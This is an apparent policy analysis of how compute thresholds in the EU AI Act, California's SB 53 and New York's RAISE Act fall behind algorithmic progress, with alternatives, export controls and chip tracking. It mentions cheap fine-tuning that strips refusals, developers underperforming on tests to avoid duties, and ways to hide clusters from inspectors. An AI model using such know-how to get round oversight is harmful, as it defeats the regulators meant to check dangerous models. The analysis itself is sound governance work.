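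California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Only developers with at least $500 million in revenue have to publish a full safety framework. Smaller developers have to produce a less stringent transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

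New York's RAISE Act also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations when the legislature first passed it in 2025. The Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect in January 2027. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the earliest threshold of this kind, also at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

### Equally capable models fall below the line

Suppose that a capability first took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

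C(t) = 10²⁵ / gᵗ

The table shows this for the older estimate of algorithmic progress, 3-fold a year, and for Ho's central estimate, 10-fold a year. The last column shows a leading developer that also started at 10²⁵ FLOP and increased the compute used in its training runs 5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend.

| Year | Compute for the 2023 capability, at 3× a year | Compute for the 2023 capability, at 10× a year | Leading developer's training run |
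|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

Legislators would have to lower the threshold each year to keep covering every model with the 2023 capability, but raise it to keep covering only the frontier. After three years, the two thresholds would be about 3,400 times apart at the slower rate of progress and 125,000 times apart at the faster one. The last column is probably too high for 2026, since the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in the middle of that year was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But even if training runs stopped growing, the values in the first two columns would keep falling.

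The same arithmetic gives the time until a new capability can slip under a threshold T:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln g

where C₀ is the compute it took at first. A capability that first appeared in a run the size of Grok 4's would fall below California's threshold after about a year and a half at 3 times a year, or about eight months at 10 times. It would fall below the EU's after 3.6 or 1.7 years. California's higher threshold spares more ordinary developers, but it also loses sight of followers sooner.

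This has probably happened already. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, below both thresholds. The official total could be higher, because the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and Epoch AI doesn't. That total would have to be at least 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The California Legislature acknowledged this possibility in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this might require further legislation.

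### More models rise above it

In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model known to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The threshold was then about half the compute of the world's best model, and it is now a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The list includes several that few people would now call advanced, such as Mistral Large, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Inflection-2. Inflection-2 used 10²⁵ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 3 used 46 times as much. The EU puts all of them in the same category unless the provider successfully argues otherwise.

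Outsiders can't count these models precisely. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission has better information because developers know how much compute they used and have to report it.

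The number of models above the thresholds should keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed California's threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its projections for 2030 range from 61 in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. In the middle scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run, so most of the 235 would be far behind the frontier.

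These forecasts assume that developers keep spending more, but cheaper hardware alone would push some models over the threshold. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million. If rental prices fell as fast as hardware price-performance has been rising, the same run would cost about $6 million three years later. A fairly ordinary company could then afford to train a model that the law presumes to be among the most capable in the world.

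Covering too many models is less dangerous than missing one, but it makes more providers do the safety work or argue for an exemption, and it gives regulators more submissions to read. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was already facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

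### What the total leaves out

Pre-training needs less compute each year, and governments could account for that by revising the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI, in the 2025 article written with people from Google DeepMind, thinks there is a more fundamental problem: total training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so a simple total was a reasonable guide. Developers now spend compute in more varied ways, some of which improve a model far more per operation than others.

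OpenAI's o1, for example, was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra reasoning training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer when answering. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same extra training compute on more pre-training. A regulator who looked only at total training compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

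However, extra post-training doesn't always help this much. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports no significant improvement from it. If that is right, about half the compute in the largest known training run added little, while o1's much smaller amount of extra training made a great difference. Total training compute can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

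Some compute that improves a model doesn't count toward the legal threshold. When a model is distilled from a larger one, the law typically counts the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger one, Behemoth. Epoch AI estimated that training Behemoth took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and listed Behemoth, but not the smaller models, among those above the EU's threshold.

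Synthetic data causes a similar problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Developers also use models to filter and grade existing data, add worked steps to mathematics problems, and build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it isn't obvious which of these uses should count.

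Epoch AI says that current rules also leave out entirely the compute spent on reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer might generate and rate millions of answers to train a good reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

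The last gap is that a count of training operations leaves out everything that happens after training. A model with a web browser, a place to run code and a good program directing it can do much more than the same model answering in a chat window. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a far better programmer mostly by connecting it to tools.

Later changes to a model also have to be very large before they create new legal duties. In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of that threshold. That could be enough to remove the model's refusals. The rule is sensible for the thousands of businesses that adapt models to their own needs, and criminals would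 be unlikely to register with the Commission under a stricter one. But it means the original developer has to consider what others might do with the weights before releasing them.

### Computing for longer instead of training for longer

Ord separates two uses of additional inference compute because they affect thresholds very differently. Developers can apply it when customers use the model, or during training to make the next model better.

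The first lets a model trained below a threshold perform like one trained above it. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times more inference compute on a task is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute. This assumes each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 5.6 times more pre-training compute, near the middle of the range. At the low end, the model would match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well above the EU's threshold.

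A 70-billion-parameter model trained with nearly 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate a 1,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one answer would take about an hour on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed and cost about $3, though generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than that. Anyone could afford this for a single important answer, but a million such answers would cost $3 million. Ord warns that the extra compute could help people who need only a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons.

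Extra inference works best on problems where the answer is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases. It also helps models above the threshold, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of training compute. Ord therefore doesn't want to abandon thresholds. The EU's threshold itself doesn't address inference, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, but once a model is covered, the EU's code of practice calls for developers to consider inference compute when they assess its risks.

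Ord's other case is using inference during training. A developer lets a model think for a long time, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It began with an untrained network, used search to find better moves than the network would choose by itself, and trained the network to predict those moves. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without search and was far stronger than any human when combined with search.

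Nobody knows how well the same loop would work for language models in general. If it did work, the developer would probably pass the thresholds, since the EU treats inference during training as training compute, but oversight could come late. Ord points out that the EU requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could improve its internal models a great deal before outsiders learned about it. The Commission narrows this gap because it interprets placing a model on the market to include some internal uses, such as when a company relies on the model to provide a service to others. A model kept purely for research could still escape notice.

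### A poor measure of risk and a useful first filter

In the 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted. Ansari summarises her argument as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much depends on what happens after training. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier.

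In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to base decisions about safeguards on the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, makes much the same case. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Capability tests are more informative, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

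Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for most of the performance of the top-scoring models but only about a third of the variation across all models. This supports both Hooker's point that a FLOP count is a poor guide to an arbitrary model's performance and Heim and Koessler's point that it helps identify the few models most likely to do something new. However, the data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still fairly new, and the link between compute and performance at the frontier may have weakened since.

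Hooker shows that nobody should treat a model as safe because it falls below a threshold, but not that a regulator could find the most capable models as cheaply and as early in some other way. Heim and Koessler make a good case for starting with compute when looking for new capabilities, but a weaker one for capabilities that have begun to spread. If a filter catches too many models, the examination that follows can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that it misses may not be examined, and the mistake may be discovered only after somebody has used the model.

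*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar middle position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the cutoff. This position fits the evidence better than abandoning thresholds or trusting them to keep working unchanged.

### Deepfakes were never the target

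Biden's order addressed models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and the EU's threshold is meant to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. Someone can clone a voice or make a fake nude with a far less capable model, so it would be unfair to count every cheap deepfake as a failure of these laws.

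Epoch AI searched for non-language models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found no audio models and no still-image generators. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took less than 10²³. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models, since Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10²³ by May 2025. Epoch AI thinks that some video models, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, probably passed 10²⁵, though it labels those estimates speculative. If video models became ten times as efficient each year, as language models may be doing, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model would take only 10²³ two years later.

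The EU regulates synthetic media separately. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated content regardless of how much compute they used. Since 2 December 2026, this has also applied to certain systems that were on the market before August, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A criminal running an open-weight model at home can ignore the rule, but it at least addresses the harm directly.

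The drift matters much more for hacking and for advice on biological weapons, because these are the harms legislators had in mind. Open models already match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and some may have used too little compute to pass either threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities. California has no equivalent power, so a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no frontier-model duties under SB 53, however dangerous the model is.

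## Replacing or repairing the threshold

A small firm that distils a leading model and publishes the result has few duties under today's thresholds, and most proposed repairs would not cover it either. Some repairs are meant to exempt ordinary models that the law now covers by accident, and others are meant to cover dangerous models that the law misses. A change that helps with one problem can make the other worse.

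### Moving the number

The EU can change its compute threshold without passing a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months.

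Under the article, the threshold could be raised or lowered. In 2023, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about half the compute of GPT-4, then a leading model. It would have to rise 25-fold, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to be about half the compute of a more recent leading model such as Grok 4. But it would have had to fall at least 27-fold by 2026 to keep covering a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023.

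Raising the threshold could also exempt models it should cover. A threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt Mistral Large and Inflection-2, as intended. But if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 is right, it would also exempt that model, which was one of the best in the world when it came out.

France and Germany still want a higher threshold. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that France had asked for an update by that August. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July both governments were pushing to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

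The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice made a similar complaint in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a fixed level of ability, because algorithmic progress makes that harder every year.

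A ranking would keep pace with the frontier automatically. However, a developer needs to know its duties before it commits to a training run, when it can't yet know how many larger models its competitors are about to release. The Commission would still have to publish a number and revise it, and Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews to do so.

The dispute is unresolved. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules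 and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced no new number for the threshold.

California has a weaker mechanism. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can change them. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a threshold meant to follow a fixed capability would be ten times too high after a one-year delay.

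### Testing the model itself

A regulator could look directly at what a model can do. The European Commission can already do this for models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The European Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026. On 23 November, its members were still scoping their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and weapons, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

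Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how to turn test results into a legal trigger. The regulator gives each model a set of benchmarks and combines the scores. In its simplest form, the rule covers a model if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T

where each s is a benchmark score and each w its weight. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the mix of scores that best captures how models differ. The regulator chooses a reference model to set T. The summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming.

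General tests like these can miss the ability that matters. A rule based on GPQA, one of the suggested tests, would treat GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview as nearly equal, despite the wide gap between them on ExploitBench. A regulator worried about hacking would have to test hacking ability directly, and replace the test when the best models neared full marks.

Rare successes are also easy to miss. Kimi K3 completed AISI's main simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who makes three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing no success, and needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. At GLM-5.2's price of about $46 per run, 22 attempts would cost around $1,000, so finding skilled testers is harder than paying for the computing.

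Developers now tune models to do well on benchmarks, but if legal duties depended on scores, a low score could save them a lot of work. A developer might use poor prompts, give the model no tools or stop the test early. A regulator would therefore need to run its own tests or check the developer's closely. Signatories to an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, make a similar complaint about the present system, which relies on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify both compute use and test results.

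Another difficulty is that the EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. An ability can be just as dangerous two years later but no longer qualify because the most advanced models have improved. The Commission can also consider a model's impact, but a trigger meant to track a particular danger needs a fixed test, such as completing a specified attack.

Providers already use evidence about capability to challenge the EU's presumption. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that they can also argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. A provider below the threshold has no reason to volunteer such evidence, so the Commission or its panel has to find the model first.

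Some people in industry want to keep compute as a measure and add tests as an option. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now, although it considers the measure imperfect. It argues that relying on benchmarks alone would leave companies unsure of their duties, because models reach the maximum scores too quickly and the benchmarks change too often and lack common standards.

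Another possible trigger is the number of people who use a model, an idea that *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* develops for the Commission. The EU already regulates online platforms more strictly once they have 45 million monthly users. A user threshold suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but is poorly suited to weapons and hacking, since a handful of users could do great damage and nobody can count the people running a downloaded model.

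The EU has chosen a much narrower test for sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned certain systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, under the law set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban covers supplying a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without major technical changes. The ban applies regardless of training compute, which is sensible because small models can already cause this harm.

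### Regulating the developer

SB 53 applies its fullest duties only to developers that exceed both its compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. Requiring both can only reduce the number of companies covered. To reach models below the compute threshold, a law would have to cover developers that meet either test.

Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

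A rule that applied to a whole company could cover everything it builds, including internal models and models improved through post-training. OpenAI's o1 needed little extra training compute, for example, but the rule would still cover it because of OpenAI's size. Annual accounts are also easier to check than the number of operations in each training run. However, a company could avoid the rule by moving work to a subsidiary unless the law counted the whole group.

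Thresholds based on a developer's revenue or spending miss small developers, including those that give capable models away. A free download brings in no revenue, however many people use it. A spending threshold also becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold, because the spending needed to reach a given capability falls as chips get cheaper as well as when algorithms improve.

A spending threshold that covered only the leading American developers could easily miss Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 broke into several versions of Firefox even though the company spends far less on compute than Anthropic. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues were also sceptical of thresholds based on general properties of the developer. Such thresholds are reasonable for deciding which developers can handle heavy paperwork, but they identify dangerous models poorly.

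### Counting models made from other models

A rule on modified models must specify when a changed model counts as new and who is responsible for it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used compute to decide both. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. A smaller change would have created a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for preventing catastrophic harm from it.

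For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's fine-tuning limit was 30% of the original compute, close to the third that the EU uses now. That much fine-tuning would cost about $63 million at the chip prices used earlier. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would cost about $40 and could be enough to remove its refusals. Neither rule makes someone who does only this $40 fine-tuning responsible as the provider of a new model.

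A better test might compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. One of six studies listed by the European Commission (2025) proposes a framework for using this comparison to decide whether a modified model is new. The comparison could identify a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests after very little training, but somebody would have to test both versions. Puri found test scores for over 5,000 language models on Hugging Face alone, so no regulator could examine every variant in depth.

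Distillation is harder to cover because the student may share no weights with its teacher. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act included models distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. This would have covered a large company's distilled model well below 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any distilled model whose compute cost $5 million or less. At the same chip prices, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens.

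A law could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The total would pass almost any threshold, but it would exaggerate the ability of weak students such as DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which did far worse than its teacher on competition mathematics. Investigators might also struggle to prove which model was the teacher, since text written by popular models circulates widely online. Counting the compute used to generate the training text, as the EU does, is fairer but usually adds very little to the total.

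### Compute as a first screen

Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compute with other measures. Compute is easy to measure, so it makes sense to screen models by compute first and then apply a more accurate measure to the models selected. Erben and colleagues think compute is still the best measure available before deployment, even though its connection with capability has weakened.

Europe already has two compute levels that could support this. The Commission's draft guidelines suggested 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final version raised this to 10²³. Providers of models above this level have documentation and copyright duties, though the Act exempts free open-source models from much of the documentation. The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes at 10²⁵ FLOP.

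Regulators could require a short test for dangerous abilities at the lower level, and impose the expensive duties only on models that do too well on the test or exceed the higher level. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported. Running AISI's network test 22 times on each of the 327 would cost about $330,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Staff would cost far more. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people even for the duties it already had.

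Combining measures also means developers gain less by stopping training just below a threshold, a form of gaming that worries the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* suggests adding complementary measures or making thresholds dynamic. Even a two-level system would need updating, because better algorithms would eventually let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute than the lower level.

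### One small model under each rule

Suppose a firm with $5 million in revenue trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, 20 billion of them written by a frontier model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $760,000. If the frontier model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generating its text adds about 2% to the total compute. The new model can carry out a network attack that the best models first managed a year earlier. The firm publishes the model's weights.

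The firm could also download an existing model of the same size and fine-tune it on just the teacher's 20 billion tokens. That would take a hundredth of the compute and cost about $7,600, plus the price of the text. The table assumes the result is equally capable.

| Rule | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from a download |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the EU threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed |
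| Lower the EU threshold to 10²³ | Covered | Firm missed, original developer covered |
| Test whether the model matches the frontier | Missed | Missed |
| Test for a fixed dangerous ability | Covered if someone tests it | Covered if someone tests it |
| $500 million in revenue or $100 million in compute spending | Missed | Missed |
| Changes above a third of the original compute | Doesn't apply | Missed |
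| Distilled models costing over $5 million in compute | Missed | Missed |
| Add the teacher's training compute | Covered if someone can prove the link | Covered if someone can prove the link |
| Screen at 10²³, then test for a fixed ability | Covered | Covered only if modified models are tested too |

Screening at 10²³ FLOP and then testing for a fixed ability is the best of these rules for the model trained from scratch. This rule covers the model because of what the model can do, without putting every firm that trains one of this size under the full safety regime. Lowering the EU threshold alone would also cover the model, but it would cover hundreds of others that may pose no comparable danger.

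The fine-tuned model is harder to catch. A regulator could make the original developer test its model after deliberately fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. But if the teacher came out after the downloaded model, the original developer could not have tested what the student would learn from it. The small firm would have to test its own version before publishing it, because an order to withdraw the model wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

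## What control over chips, data centres and model access can still do

Governments can control some of the hardware that trains and runs models, even if they can't recall a model once it is published, and developers can decide who gets the weights. Hardware controls work best against activities that need a lot of hardware. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. One AI agent writing 50 tokens a second with R1 needs about 1% of an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, so a million agents need more than 9,000 H100s. Inspectors can find the owner of 9,000 chips but have no realistic way to find one person running one agent on a gaming card.

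Training a strong model from scratch still takes enough compute to be visible. Repeating the training of Kimi K2.5, the open model that nearly matched GPT-5, would take one H100 about 465 years. If training kept getting 10 times as efficient each year, then about 2.7 years from now a single H100 could train an equally capable model in one year. If efficiency tripled each year instead, that would become possible 5.6 years from now.

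### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some Chinese companies have instead rented these chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The data centre rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

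Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already supplied more than this to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

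At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in a little over seven months. A year later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 75 days if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 22 days if it improves 10-fold. Better chips don't weaken the limit in the same way, because a faster chip uses up more of it. The Bureau would therefore have to lower the limit only as algorithms improve.

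Export controls hold up better when they keep a rival at a fixed fraction of the leader's compute. If a rival has a tenth of the compute that a new capability requires, and its compute stays the same, it has to wait about a year if algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, or 2.1 years if they become 3 times more efficient. The delay starts again with each new capability, so faster algorithmic progress shortens it but doesn't eliminate it. The delay also shrinks if the rival acquires chips faster than the leader does.

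Strict controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones encourage evasion. So far, the difficulty of making advanced chips has helped the controls work.

### Checking customers and finding clusters

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates this data as usable for oversight today. Under one proposal, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The November rule adds some oversight by requiring data centres to investigate who ultimately owns or controls their customers. It is designed to stop Chinese companies from getting around the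 chip ban, and doesn't require anyone to ask whether an American customer is training something dangerous.

Software can also recognise training from its use of power and network capacity. In tests on data from a research computing centre, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If one job in a hundred was a training run, a classifier that mislabelled 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs would still be wrong in about five alarms out of six. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to fool them.

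Governments could ask for reports on hardware as well as on customers. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could do 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in about a month. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold in a year, a cluster a tenth as large could then train an equally capable model in the same time, and its owner would not have had to report either the cluster or the model.

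Inspectors would also have to find clusters that nobody reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the cluster size at which each method of enforcing an international agreement on AI stops working. The last column of the table applies two rates of algorithmic progress to a training run that now takes 10,000 H100s.

| Size in H100s | Power | Known data centres at least this large | Can satellites pick it out? | Years until the same capability needs only this many (10× / 3× a year) |
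|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Usually | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere in between | Much harder | 1.0 / 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | No distinctive exterior | 2.0 / 4.2 |

The satellite result comes from one study, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, and they have informants and sales records too. But the estimates assume that nobody is hiding the building. If someone were actively hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a secret cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Methods for training one model across several distant sites are also improving, which weakens any control that relies on finding one large building.

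### Trackers and locks on the chips

Tracking chips from the factory is easier than searching for them later. It doesn't get harder as training needs fewer chips, but each missing chip matters more. Repeating Kimi K2.5's training in 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s, less than one ten-thousandth of the world's stock, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that on the order of a million of these have no known owner.

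A chip could help to prove where it is. A server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time t that this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Slow connections make a chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method relies on keeping the key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this its main security problem.

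Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within a year of the Act becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department several options, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be unannounced, since a smuggler can prepare for a scheduled one. In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill, and the final text was expected in December.

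The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports Foster on feasibility. It concludes that location checks would cost a significant but manageable amount, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Investigators would still have to follow up leads, such as a chip that stops responding, in person. The report also warns that the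 method has serious shortcomings that supporters have paid too little attention to.

Other proposals would let a government limit what a chip does. In one design, a chip needs a renewable digital licence and drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. In another, the chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches a set total. Ansari rates both as needing more research. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and it would then take about 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

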